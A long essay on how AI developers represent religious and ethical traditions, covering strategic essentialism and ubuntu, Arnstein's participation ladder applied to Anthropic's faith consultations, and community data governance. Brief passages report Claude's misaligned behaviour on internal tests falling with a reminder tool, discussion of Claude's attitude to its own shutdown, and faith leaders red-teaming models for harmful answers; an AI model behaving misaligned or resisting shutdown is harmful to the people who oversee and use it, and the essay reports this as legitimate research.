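Defenders of these appeals can reply that somebody has to state a people's values in public, and that an elected government has the best claim to do so. Voters authorised it and can remove it, which satisfies two of Pitkin's grounds for representation. Parliaments already decide what schools teach and which days are public holidays. An AI company in San Francisco has no comparable mandate, and neither does an anthropologist or philosopher who considers the government's reading of the Upanishads crude.

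This is a strong argument about who should make the rules. If India's parliament decided what chatbots may tell schoolchildren about caste, a company would need a much better reason than its own preferences to refuse. China and Saudi Arabia can't make the argument, because they don't hold competitive national elections, and Russia has jailed or barred too many of Putin's opponents to make it convincingly.

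A government's electoral support is weaker evidence of what a tradition teaches. India's BJP won about 37% of the vote in 2024, and people voted for it because of jobs, roads and welfare as well as religion. Hindus in Nepal and Bali had no vote, and an Indian election can't settle what a Pali discourse means. Majorities are also the least likely to notice what a slogan leaves out. A small, powerless group may have good reason to present itself as united, a practice called strategic essentialism, but a state that does the same can use its police against anyone who contradicts that image.

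So a developer can follow a country's lawful rule there without repeating the government's account of the rule's origins. A model's guidance could include the summit's slogan along with its Buddhist and Dalit history. If a Chinese regulator requires a companion app to respect socialist core values, the developer can record that as Chinese law. The requirement shouldn't go into the model's account of Confucian ethics, where a student in Seoul or Nairobi would take it for something Confucius taught.

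## Simplifying a tradition on purpose to gain representation

Scholars and activists from excluded groups sometimes present a tradition as more united than it is because they expect ministries and AI companies to ignore them otherwise. This is called strategic essentialism, a phrase that the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak coined and later regretted.

### What Spivak proposed

Spivak coined the term "strategic essentialism" in a 1984 interview with Elizabeth Grosz, according to *Everybody's Afraid of Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak*. She developed the idea in an essay on the Subaltern Studies group, historians who wanted to credit Indian peasants and workers for their part in making history. Policemen, landlords and bureaucrats had written most of the surviving records, and the historians used these records to work out how rebels thought. They sometimes wrote as if a single peasant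 consciousness lay behind the revolts.

Spivak, in *Subaltern Studies* (1985), doubted that anyone could recover a shared peasant consciousness. She thought a group's apparently single will is the effect of many strands, including economics, sexuality and language. But she defended historians' attempts to recover it as "a strategic use of positivist essentialism in a scrupulously visible political interest". "Positivist" here means treating the peasants' consciousness as a fact to be discovered, and "scrupulously visible" means that the historians should be open about their political purpose.

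Her model was class consciousness as Marx understood it. Workers unite as workers to abolish the conditions that make them a class, so if they succeed, they no longer need the identity that united them.

Spivak added conditions to this strategy in December 1988, in a conversation that appeared in Spanish as *En una palabra* (Spivak and Rooney, 2024). Members of a movement have to keep criticising their own unifying slogan, even when this seems counterproductive, and not only after they have won. Otherwise the strategy becomes a fixed essentialist position. It also matters who uses it, because historians challenging their own country's official history are in a different position from professors at powerful American universities, among whom Spivak counted herself. A strategy suits a particular situation, so nobody should treat it as a theory.

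Gayatri Spivak backed away from her phrase "strategic essentialism" because she thought it gave American academics, who had taken it up to her surprise, an alibi for essentialism. Emory University's guide to her work quotes her later complaint that people used it as "a union ticket for essentialism" and never wondered what "strategy" meant. She said she had given up the phrase but not the concept. Decades after coining the phrase, she told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that she took the concept back because it had become a formula to "justify everything and anything".

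In the popular version of strategic essentialism, which appears in Oxford University Press' *Key Thinker*, oppressed groups briefly ignore their differences. Spivak's 1988 conditions are stricter because they require people to criticise their own slogan throughout, which they can't do while ignoring their differences.

### The argument and its weak points

The popular version rests on three premises:

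1. An excluded group needs a common voice to be heard.
2. A common voice requires simplification.
3. The group can drop the simplification later.

There is good evidence of this exclusion. According to *Insidious by Design* (2026), a student who asks a language model how African countries can develop gets an earnest answer that is moderately critical of colonialism but shows almost no knowledge of what African thinkers have written about it. A contributor to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, who had worked on AI policy at the United Nations, wrote that "Global South" stakeholders can't protect their interests on their own while others keep excluding them.

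But a common voice can give outsiders a false picture. Spivak told Dawn about a video in which women visiting a village in West Bengal sang with the local women that they would neither give nor receive dowry. When Spivak went to the village and asked a mother-in-law how much dowry she had received, the woman said 40,000 rupees. An official who had seen only the video would have been badly misinformed about the village.

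The second premise is weaker, because people can agree on a demand without agreeing on the reasons for it. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain often recalled that the members of a UNESCO committee on human rights agreed on a list of rights provided nobody asked them why. African researchers could likewise demand money for speech data in African languages without claiming that Africans share a theory of the person. Groups can also make a demand together and still name their differences. EngageMedia's *Alternative ethical frameworks for AI* describes an essay in which four Indigenous scholars argue that people should treat AI systems as kin, and name the Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought they draw on.

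Advocates have to leave out detail because ministers won't read a long account of the varieties of ubuntu. But advocates can simplify without claiming an agreement that doesn't exist. For example, writing "many southern African philosophers argue" instead of "Africans believe" adds only three words.

A false claim of agreement harms people with little influence in the group most, because others usually decide what to leave out. Spivak's essay quotes the historian Ranajit Guha on peasant rebels, who regarded members of their community who wouldn't join them as siding with the enemy. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) discusses a milder case, raised in a feminist critique by Mensah and van Wynsberghe. They warn that patriarchal interpretations of ubuntu may reproduce women's marginalisation, and point out that the mines and waste sites AI depends on often harm women farmers and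 carers. If advocates have told the world that Africans value harmony, a woman who complains about such a site can seem disloyal to Africa as well as troublesome.

The third premise is the weakest. Simplified claims tend to become broader as people repeat them. In 2020 the technologist Sabelo Mhlambi published one of the best-known ubuntu proposals, which criticises automated decision systems. Berkman Klein Center's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), a notice of his paper, calls ubuntu a "Sub-Saharan African philosophy". EngageMedia's retelling calls it "the basis of African philosophy". That post says it lacks the space to do justice to each philosophy, but readers who repeat the phrase will probably leave out this caveat.

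Ethical traditions also lack the natural end point of Spivak's model, in which workers may hope to abolish class. People who campaign for ubuntu don't hope to abolish it, and if the simplified version wins them a place in a policy document, they have good reason to keep using it. The Maya Kaqchikel thinker Aura Cumes, whom Spivak's Spanish translator cites, proposes a "defensive essentialism" against the essentialism that colonisers imposed, but warns against fixed stories about an "authentic" past.

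### An ubuntu proposal read closely

Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, make one of the more practical ubuntu proposals. They regard trust as a relationship that developers have to earn from a community over time, and object that the European Union's framework for trustworthy AI treats it as a property that engineers can build into a system and auditors can check. They derive four principles from ubuntu: communitarianism, respect for others, integrity, and "design publicity". They want developers to work with communities for the long term and record whom they consulted and how they used those people's values.

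Their claims about Africa are sweeping and, read literally, cover a software engineer in Lagos, a Coptic monk in Egypt and a Somali herder. They describe "the nature of African communities" as communal, collectivist and based on shared values, in contrast to Western societies, which they associate more with individual values and competition. They also write that Afro-communitarianism is unique in combining communal solidarity with individual dignity.

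They qualify the proposal by calling ubuntu *an* African philosophy, finding much of what AI researchers have written about it somewhat superficial, and accepting that their principles may overlap with others. They mention the American communitarians Michael Sandel and Michael Walzer, as well as Confucian, Russian and Latin American versions of communitarianism. They also want to adapt existing tools rather than replace them. But in these qualifications they mostly acknowledge variety outside Africa. In the passage on communitarianism, they name Western thinkers who disagree with each other but describe African communities as sharing a nature.

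The proposal doesn't need its claim about the nature of African communities. The case for long-term collaboration would be just as strong without it, and the advice to record who was consulted would apply equally well in Glasgow. The claim may attract readers who want an alternative to Western ethics, but it adds little else to the proposal. Amugongo and colleagues may also believe it, in which case it is ordinary essentialism. An outsider often can't tell whether a generalisation is a deliberate simplification or a sincere belief, which is one reason Spivak wanted the strategy to be visible.

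### What African critics reply

In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, Yilma (2025) accepts that AI ethics has neglected African thought but doubts that ubuntu can fill the gap. He finds the values usually associated with it, such as solidarity and harmony, too generic to guide anyone. Even the African human rights commission lists "Ubuntu" and "communitarian ethos" as separate items, though ubuntu is itself a communitarian ethos. He also objects that most writers assume ubuntu is pan-African.

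Yilma then checked whether African governments use ubuntu in their AI strategies. Of the five national strategies available in English, only Benin's drew on ubuntu, and only indirectly. The continental strategies offered no distinctive African ethic either. Five countries out of 55 is a small sample, and leaving out strategies published only in French may have skewed it. Still, the rarity of ubuntu in African governments' own AI strategies counts against presenting it as Africa's common voice. Yilma wants African institutions to define an African AI ethics that leaves room for diversity.

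Afrika Techno Policy criticises how authors use ubuntu. They typically describe a problem with AI, introduce ubuntu as the answer, and praise care and solidarity, but don't show what would change. Privacy is an exception. A woman who lets an app read her contacts reveals her friends' phone numbers, and she can't consent on their behalf. Authors who start from relationships have used this kind of point to argue for collective control of data. Feminist ethics also supports that conclusion, so the argument doesn't depend on all Africans thinking alike.

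Some philosophers reject ubuntu more broadly. In 2013 Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi declared "the end of ubuntu", arguing that South Africa's new black elite had promoted it for its own purposes and that its ideals suited a pre-modern way of life. Metz (2014), in *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, replied that the serious study and political use of ubuntu had only just begun. Matolino (2015), in *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu*, stood by the original argument, and Adeate (2022), in *The end of ubuntu*, extended this scepticism. Politicians' misuse of an idea doesn't refute it, so Metz can grant much of the political criticism and still defend ubuntu as an ethical theory. But a model that presents ubuntu as what Africans believe leaves out African philosophers who have spent years arguing against it.

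### When advocacy becomes training data

A person who reads a campaign document can usually see who wrote it, when, and why. A language model trained on the same document may pick up the author and date, but its training doesn't reliably connect a sentence about Africans with the campaign behind it. If fifty papers call ubuntu the African view of the person and two dispute this, the model will probably give the majority view unless the user asks about the dispute.

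The audience changes too. An advocate may have simplified ubuntu to persuade officials in Brussels, but a student in Nairobi may encounter that version when she asks a chatbot whether to take a job abroad against her parents' wishes. If the chatbot tells her that in African culture the community comes first, the answer does nothing for African representation and may push her toward a choice she doesn't want. The simplification also stops being temporary. The advocates may win their clause and move on, but their text stays online for the next model to learn from, along with articles that earlier models helped write. Such text is hard to retract, as Spivak found when she disowned the phrase "strategic essentialism" and people kept using it for more than thirty years.

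*Insidious by Design* provides some evidence of the result. The models it studied wrote African characters who expressed their personhood mainly through family sacrifice and communal duty. The study attributes this to an individualist view of African life and denies that it represents ubuntu. The finding doesn't show that advocacy caused the pattern, since models also learn from novels, charity appeals and colonial ethnography. A proper test would train one model with the advocacy texts and one without, then compare the characters they write. But advocates have written so much of the text on narrow subjects such as ubuntu and AI that their wording probably has a large influence there.

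Advocacy can also become a scoring standard. *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025), which covers ten African countries, uses two ideas from ubuntu, collective well-being and community involvement, as criteria for judging models' career advice. Training a model to score well on those criteria might produce more of the self-sacrificing characters that *Insidious by Design* criticises.

Writing less about African ethics would make things worse, because models would then rely even more on what outsiders wrote. Putting the limits of a claim in the same sentence as the claim would help more. "Several southern African philosophers argue that a person becomes a person through others" stays accurate when somebody quotes it alone. By contrast, *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) describes ubuntu as moral beliefs that "define the African way of life" and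 mentions Africa's shift toward individualism only in a separate sentence, which a quotation can easily leave out.

### When the strategy is defensible

Spivak's conditions and the problem of training data suggest four requirements:

- The speakers belong to the group, and a more accurate account has failed or would clearly fail to get them a hearing.
- They want something specific, such as a clause or a seat on a committee, so that everyone can tell when the campaign is over.
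- Members who would lose by the simplification can object to it in public, and the advocates report their objections.
- The simplified version stays in the request. It doesn't go into datasets, school courses or tests that are supposed to describe the tradition.

UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states adopted, lists "living in peaceful, just and interconnected societies" among its values. Yilma cites Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a member of the drafting group, as saying that the group added this clause to include "the African philosophy of Ubuntu" along with Buddhism and Taoism. The drafters let one philosophy represent a whole continent, though nothing shows that they thought of this as a strategy.

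The clause partly meets the first requirement. Six of the 24 experts came from Africa, but UNESCO chose them, and there is no sign that they tried a more detailed account first. The clause clearly meets the second requirement, because the drafting ended when the states adopted the text. It is doubtful that it meets the third. The recommendation says that AI should not undermine people's freedom to make their own decisions, which gives some protection to a woman at odds with her community, but a reader can't find out whether any African expert objected to using ubuntu.

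The clause does best on the fourth requirement, because it doesn't name ubuntu or say anything about what Africans believe. A model trained on it would learn that interconnection is valuable without learning anything false about Africa. But Yilma criticizes this same lack of detail, since the clause mentions interconnection without context and gives a developer little idea of what to do differently. The drafters' simplification was defensible mainly because so little of it reached the final text, which also meant that ubuntu gained little influence.

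## Telling real consultation from token inclusion

Being invited to a meeting can give a tradition as little influence as being mentioned in a vague clause of a UN document. AI companies have recently begun consulting religious leaders, mostly in private. Outsiders can seldom observe the decisions this advice might affect, so they have to judge whether a consultation was token from visible evidence such as who attended, when it was held, and what changed afterwards.

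### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser to the US government's Model Cities programme for poor neighbourhoods, had seen many officials claim that residents had "participated". Her paper *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power people had over the result. The right-hand column below adds invented equivalents for an AI company.

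| Rung | What officials do | Equivalent for an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Seat people on powerless committees to win their support | Brief some clergy, then list them on a web page as advisers |
| 2. Therapy | Treat the people themselves as the problem | Run workshops to cure believers of their fear of chatbots |
| 3. Informing | Explain a plan, with no channel for replies | Present a finished constitution in a webinar |
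| 4. Consultation | Ask for opinions without promising to use them | Discuss the constitution with theologians for two days |
| 5. Placation | Let people advise, but keep the right to judge the advice | Appoint an advisory board and overrule it at will |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate and share decisions | Publish guidance on Islamic law only if a council of jurists agrees |
| 7. Delegated power | Give people most of the votes | Give the jurists a majority on the committee that writes it |
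| 8. Citizen control | Let people run the programme | Hand the whole assistant over to a religious body |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs nonparticipation, the next three tokenism, and the top three citizen power. Consultation counts as tokenism because people may speak but have no assurance that anyone will take their views into account.

Her own examples show that consultation can still change a plan. Local shopkeepers in Denver were overcharging residents, and planners assumed that the residents needed lessons in shopping. The residents replied that the shopkeepers also gave them credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The consultation was more than token in that it changed the plan, but the residents had no power to make the planners listen the next time.

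Arnstein admitted that a real ladder might have 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. The second point matters for religions. If a company gives a bishop a veto, he moves to the sixth rung, but the nuns in his diocese may stay on the third. Arnstein mentioned the church as an institution where priests and laymen were demanding power.

### Participation-washing

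Participation-washing means presenting people's involvement as shared power when they have little or none. Sloane and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers against it and distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) gives as an example of participation as work the unpaid contribution people make when a company trains a model on their data without asking. Its example of consultation is a one-off focus group. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which communities help decide whether and how to build a model.

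Companies can gain a lot from participation without sharing any power. According to *Power to the People?* (2022), large American firms adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s because consulting users improved the products and saved money. Users got better tools, but the process didn't have to benefit participants and was unlikely to empower them. A company could likewise sell a better chatbot after learning from a rabbi how to talk to the bereaved, without letting any Jewish community decide anything.

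### Seven tests

Most of what an outsider should check follows from things that went wrong in Arnstein's cases.

People who join after the main choices have been made can usually change only details. In New Haven, residents demanded to know why they had no part in drafting a funding proposal, and the director replied that they would be deeply involved once the money came.

Arnstein described officials who placed a few hand-picked "worthy" poor people on boards where others could easily outvote them. A good sign of real consultation is that a company lets outside groups, especially its critics, choose some of the participants.

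Participants need to know the alternatives and be able to add questions to the agenda, including whether the product should exist. Surveys kept finding that poor mothers wanted small playgrounds, but most of the mothers didn't know what else they could ask for. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

Unpaid meetings favour people whose employers cover their time. One woman complained that the surveyor earned $3 an hour while her own washing didn't get done. But a large fee can discourage criticism, so a modest, published rate is probably best.

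**Freedom to speak.** If participants can't describe a meeting, the public hears only the company's version.

**The power to refuse** begins at partnership. A modest form would let people withdraw their names or block a description of their own tradition.

Real consultation should have a **traceable effect**. Someone should be able to point to a change, explain which advice led to it, and say what the company rejected. Denver's planners could have done this.

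Only one of these tests, whether the advice had an effect, can show that a consultation wasn't token. The others help an outsider estimate whether the advice was likely to matter, and whether future advice will matter when the company finds it inconvenient.

### Anthropic's meetings

Anthropic has held the best-documented of these consultations. It sought comments from people in various fields and traditions while writing Claude's constitution, which it published in January 2026. According to Aleteia (2026), Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley and former technology executive, contributed to revisions of the document before the company's first summit with Christians.

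That summit took place on 30 and 31 March. Greg Cootsona, a Presbyterian minister who directs AI and Faith, describes it in the organisation's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. He and 14 other Christian scholars spent an afternoon and a full day with at least four employees in a boardroom at the company's San Francisco headquarters. The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026) reports that they discussed grieving users, users at risk of self-harm, Claude's attitude to its own shutdown, and whether Claude could be a "child of God". One anonymous participant told the newspaper that most of the discussion was with the researchers who study how the models work internally.

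Cootsona's notes give an example of how hard such advice is to use. Someone at the meeting described an earlier discussion about users in despair. A Catholic had suggested that Claude remind them that they are children of God and can find a way back through repentance. A Buddhist had traced the problem to attachment and cited the teaching that people have no soul. Someone apparently also suggested that Claude could learn to integrate the two. Cootsona was right to wonder how, because each answer rests on a claim about the person that the other tradition rejects. A company that consults both traditions still has to decide which users get which answer.

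Anthropic broadened its consultations in April. Scientific American reports a late-April meeting with participants from Judaism, Hinduism, Mormonism, Sikhism and the Greek Orthodox Church. Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and member of the Baha'i community, spent two days at the company that month with technologists, theologians and other investors. Her Religion News Service article, *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026), praises the seriousness of the conversation and tells fellow investors that it signals where the real opportunity lies. By May the company had met more than 15 groups. *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Swami Sarvapriyananda, who leads the Vedanta Society of New York, visited San Francisco twice and spoke about the meetings at Oxford in August.

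Outsiders could learn little at first. Some participants had signed nondisclosure agreements, which Anthropic later lifted. The March group followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what was discussed but not who was there. In October, Ramesh found that some participants still regarded details as confidential.

### The reminder experiment

Anthropic has described an experiment that came out of a session. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation kept returning to the role other people play in moral development, such as a mentor who acts as an external conscience. To see whether something similar could help a model, the company's researchers gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the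 tool into Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests.

Anthropic says it hasn't yet separated the effect of the reminder from the effect of pausing, a distinction that matters for judging the consultation. Suppose Claude misbehaved in 20 of 100 tasks without the tool, in 11 with a tool that returned only "continue", and in 10 with the real reminder. Nearly all the benefit would then come from the pause, and little from the content of the commitments. If Claude instead misbehaved in 19 tasks with the "continue" tool, the content would account for most of the improvement.

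Even then, it would be hard to call this the influence of a religious tradition. Many traditions share the idea of a mentor as external conscience, and the company credits scholars of neuroscience and character. The experiment is good evidence that a conversation affected Anthropic's research, but not that Sikhs or Catholics changed how Claude treats its users.

### Praise and doubts

Participants have mostly been complimentary. Meghan Sullivan, the Notre Dame philosopher, said that a year earlier she wouldn't have called Anthropic a company that cared about religious ethics. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told The Washington Post that some guests had at first wondered whether the company, then in a dispute with the Pentagon, wanted political allies. He and the three other participants the newspaper interviewed came to think the company was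 sincere.

Green also rejects the charge of ethics washing, because religious thinkers would soon notice a fake consultation and the backlash would hurt the company. This is a reasonable argument that the people in the room were sincere, but guests who spend two days with a company can't observe its later training decisions. Green recalled that people in his meeting weren't sure what to do with the information. Cootsona came to a related conclusion, that no single room exists where people make the decisions about AI.

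Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts it is worth asking whether executives mean what they say. She would look instead at what companies do and what their business model rewards. She also worries that religious language around AI could encourage tribal loyalty and give leaders more power over their followers. Her first point is more useful to outsiders, who can check what a company does but not what motivates it.

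Wakanyi Hoffman, a Kenyan scholar who works on ubuntu and AI, objected that the consultation came too late. She is right about the largest choices. By the March meeting, Claude had been on the market for about three years, so it was too late for anyone there to decide whether to build it or which languages to favour in its training. The objection is weaker for later models and for the constitution, which Anthropic revises.

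In an essay, the Cosmos Institute criticizes the agenda, arguing that Anthropic asked the traditions how to form Claude's character but not what Claude's users should remain able to do for themselves, which religious schools have thought about for centuries. When the essay's author asked Chloe Lubinski, who leads Anthropic's work with the traditions, what AI does to people's character, she called it a vital question but said the answer lay across society. Participants could evidently raise other subjects, since Sullivan's group discussed chatbots for third graders, but Anthropic chose the main subject.

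| Test | Evidence from Anthropic's meetings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Some people commented on the constitution while the company was writing it; the summits came after publication | Mixed |
| Selection | The company issued the invitations, some after asking for suggested names | Weak |
| Agenda | The company chose the moral formation of Claude; guests could raise other subjects | Weak |
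| Pay | The company's account doesn't mention payment | Unknown |
| Freedom to speak | The company lifted the nondisclosure agreements; several guests have spoken or written publicly | Fairly good, after a poor start |
| Power to refuse | Guests could decline to come, but not block anything | Fail |
| Traceable effect | One experiment followed from a session; a priest contributed to revisions, but the public can't match passages to advice | Partial |

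This is consultation on Arnstein's ladder. It has had some effect on research, so calling it empty would be unfair. The easiest improvement would be a public record of changes to the constitution that lists the advice behind each change, as well as the advice Anthropic rejected and why. This wouldn't require giving participants a vote, and it would let Cootsona find out what effect his two days had.

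### What other companies have done

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their answers with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI adopted some changes where they didn't. That passes the test of effect better than anything Anthropic has published. But a survey consults individuals rather than a tradition, because respondents answer alone and can't argue about what their own texts require. Arnstein's point about playgrounds applies too, since respondents can react only to the options they know about.

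Microsoft gave religious people a more specific task. *Technology for Religious Empowerment* describes a study with 48 people from 11 faiths, which produced six design values, and a workshop in which Seattle-area faith leaders tried to provoke harmful answers from AI models. The leaders work with people in crisis, and they found vulnerabilities that were new to the researchers. The format is promising because it uses knowledge the leaders have, and because a company can show whether it fixed each fault. Microsoft doesn't say in the document which faults it fixed, though it openly calls serving religious communities a "business imperative".

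Its older project does worse on timing. Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican initiative, in 2020. Jewish and Muslim leaders joined almost three years later, at a ceremony covered in GeekWire's *Tech gets religion on AI*. By then the document had its six principles, including transparency, impartiality and reliability, which the leaders could endorse but hadn't shaped. A reader would have trouble guessing from the list that any religion was involved.

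Google's reported contacts with religion are mostly private meetings. According to Religion News Service's *Why Anthropic is helping unveil the pope's new encyclical on AI* (2026), the Vatican's Minerva Dialogues, which began in about 2016, brought church officials together with Silicon Valley figures, including Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Fortune (2026) reports that Vatican representatives also met privately for years with executives from Google, Microsoft and Cisco. Shortly before the 2026 encyclical, executives from Google, Amazon and Meta met briefly with the pope and then had a session of several hours at the French embassy in Rome. TechCentral.ie's *Tech giants lobbied Pope Leo XIV* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, calls this part of a campaign to influence the Vatican. If so, the companies were trying to persuade the Vatican rather than seek its advice.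 Arnstein put citizens' committees on her lowest rung when officials used them to educate and persuade their members. The Vatican is much harder to manipulate than a neighbourhood committee, but a company shouldn't count a lobbying visit as consultation.

A Geneva-based interfaith group organised the first Faith-AI Covenant roundtable in New York in spring 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI both attended. The group hopes to agree on norms that companies will follow, and plans further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, calls such efforts a distraction at best. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objects that they take it for granted that these systems will be built and ask only how to make them good. The objection is to the agenda,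 and it applies to every company involved.

### Public bodies and regional seats

International organisations also write ethical principles for AI, and critics usually judge these organisations by which regions their members come from. Gupta and Heath's *AI ethics groups are repeating one of society's classic mistakes* reports that the Global AI Ethics Consortium had no founding members from academic institutions or research centres in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. UNICEF's advisory group on AI for children had nobody from Africa, Asia or the Middle East, though these regions have the highest concentrations of young people.

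UNESCO did better with its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Africans made up a quarter of the experts who drafted it, compared with about 17% of the world's population. The experts were involved early because they wrote the first draft. UNESCO then invited public comment, and governments negotiated the final text. One traceable effect is the clause on interconnected societies, which the drafters added partly to reflect ubuntu. But UNESCO chose the experts, and only governments could reject the result.

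In 2026, on the Secretary-General's recommendation, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The selection rules call for geographical and gender balance and allow at most two members of any nationality, but they don't mention religions or ethical traditions.

Regional seats probably do not represent traditions at all. More than nine in ten Hindus live in India, which has about 17% of the world's people but can hold at most two of the panel's 40 seats (5%). An Indian member might not be Hindu, or might be a Hindu who has never read any Hindu philosophy. Members serve in a personal capacity, so even a devout one has no mandate to speak for other believers. Classifying people by where their institution is located is even cruder, because a Nigerian philosopher at Oxford counts as European.

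Counting members by region is therefore a better way to find gaps in consultation than to show that consultation was adequate. A body with no African members has very probably missed something that Africans would have told it, but one with six may still have heard nothing about ubuntu, Ethiopian Orthodoxy or the Maliki school of Islamic law.

If religions had seats, governments would nominate compliant clerics, and traditions without clergy would get nothing. Such seats also seem unnecessary on the UN panel, whose job is to summarise research. UNESCO has more to justify because it declares values on behalf of humanity. It could keep regional seats and, for each tradition its text claims to reflect, publish who explained that tradition to the drafters and which words changed as a result.

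### Can early talks meet this standard?

A company might reply that all this is premature. Anthropic describes its work as in its early phases. People speak more freely in informal talks than in negotiations, and a company that had to offer every guest a veto would probably invite nobody. It is also not obvious that guests should have a veto, since fifteen Christians whom a company happened to invite have no mandate from other Christians, let alone from Claude's Hindu and secular users.

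Much of this is right. Arnstein herself wrote that inviting opinions can be a legitimate step towards full participation, and called consultation a sham only when nothing else accompanies it. It would be silly to mark down a first conversation because the participants had no vote. But the tests of timing, freedom to speak and effect are fair from the first day because none of them requires shared control. A company can let its guests speak freely and later tell them what it did with their advice, without giving them a vote.

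Companies also can't call their consultation "early" indefinitely. The Minerva Dialogues are about ten years old, and religious leaders still have no say in decisions at any of the large AI companies. A company that wants the benefit of the doubt could announce when it will report back and which decisions it may later give them a say in. The narrowest right of refusal would be a sensible place to start. Sikh organisations, for example, could get the right to reject a description of Sikh teaching, without gaining control over what Claude tells anyone else.

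The standard should also depend on how the company uses the meetings. If it treats them as private research, it owes its guests courtesy, pay and an honest account. If it cites them to show that the world's religions back its model's values, it is claiming authority that only consultation on the upper rungs of the ladder could provide.

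## Building data, rules and tests with communities

A company that consults members of a tradition asks for their advice and then decides for itself. In a participatory method, the members share in the decisions, which puts the project on the upper rungs of Arnstein's ladder. They may collect the data, write the rules a model follows, or help decide whether to release it.

A hypothetical hospital in Leicester wants an AI assistant to answer Muslim patients' questions about prayer, fasting and food. Most of these patients follow the Hanafi school, but a minority, mainly from Somali families, follow the Shafi'i school.

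### Purpose and the right to refuse

The hospital can bring the community a plan, which gives people something definite to criticise, or it can ask an open question. Asking an open question takes longer, but the hospital might learn that patients would rather have a second Muslim chaplain than a chatbot.

Either way, asking for general values is a poor start. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* describes a project in which groups wrote rules for their own chatbots. They easily agreed on ideas such as "be fair" but struggled to say what these meant for a model's behaviour. AI for Faith, an interfaith group in the *Community Model Library*, wanted a model that would represent its own faith and values without ranking belief systems, which could be hard to combine. People returning from long prison terms had a more specific problem. Therapists employed by parole departments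 could tell parole agents what their clients had said, so the group wrote rules for the model to recommend a lawyer before a parole officer. The hospital would probably learn more by asking patients what existing chatbots get wrong.

People also need a chance to refuse before the hospital signs a contract. The hospital could ask each participant for consent, ask the community as a body, or do both. Individual consent protects dissenters, but some material isn't one person's to give. A singer can agree to a recording of her voice, but the song may belong to her whole clan.

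Indigenous peoples have developed some of the most thorough rules on this. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) has four parts:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them.
- **Authority to control:** They decide how data represents them, and have collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent.
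- **Responsibility:** Those who use the data must show openly how it supports the people concerned, and help them build their own data skills.
- **Ethics:** The people concerned assess harms and benefits, and records accompanying the data state its origin, purpose and limits on reuse.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote CARE to complement FAIR, a set of open-science principles that aim to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. An archive could follow FAIR fully and still publish a ceremony that its owners wanted to keep private. The alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) calls CARE a minimum standard, gives priority to local communities' own rules, and applies the principles to existing data. Applying them to existing data is demanding for AI developers, whose training data may include old field notes and recordings.

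CARE doesn't settle what happens when a community consents but some members refuse. It is also an imperfect fit for the Leicester hospital, because it rests on Indigenous peoples' right to govern themselves. Islam has no comparable governing body, and its scripture is public. But the hospital could still record what each contribution is for and ask permission again before using it for anything else.

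### Recruiting across factions

Mosque leaders could nominate participants quickly, and their support would reassure many patients. But a leader could nominate his friends and present their views as the whole congregation's. The hospital can ask leaders to announce the project without letting them choose all the participants, and it can let participants vote in private.

A lottery is harder for one faction to control, but it can miss small groups. If 10% of the Muslim patients are Shafi'i, a lottery for 20 places will select none of them about 12% of the time. Reserving places for each school prevents this, though the organisers then have to decide which divisions matter. A panel with the right number of Shafi'is might still have no women, or nobody who has ever been a patient.

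Language can exclude people too. OpenAI required participants in its 2025 survey to read English, although they could explain their choices in their own language. The same requirement in Leicester would exclude some older patients, who may need the assistant most.

### Gathering speech: Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes. When it wanted software that could recognise spoken Māori, it asked the public to read phrases aloud. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases, which produced more than 300 hours of speech.

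Te Hiku used the recordings to train a speech recogniser. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that it is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for bilingual speech. The broadcaster has also built a synthetic voice and an app for practising pronunciation.

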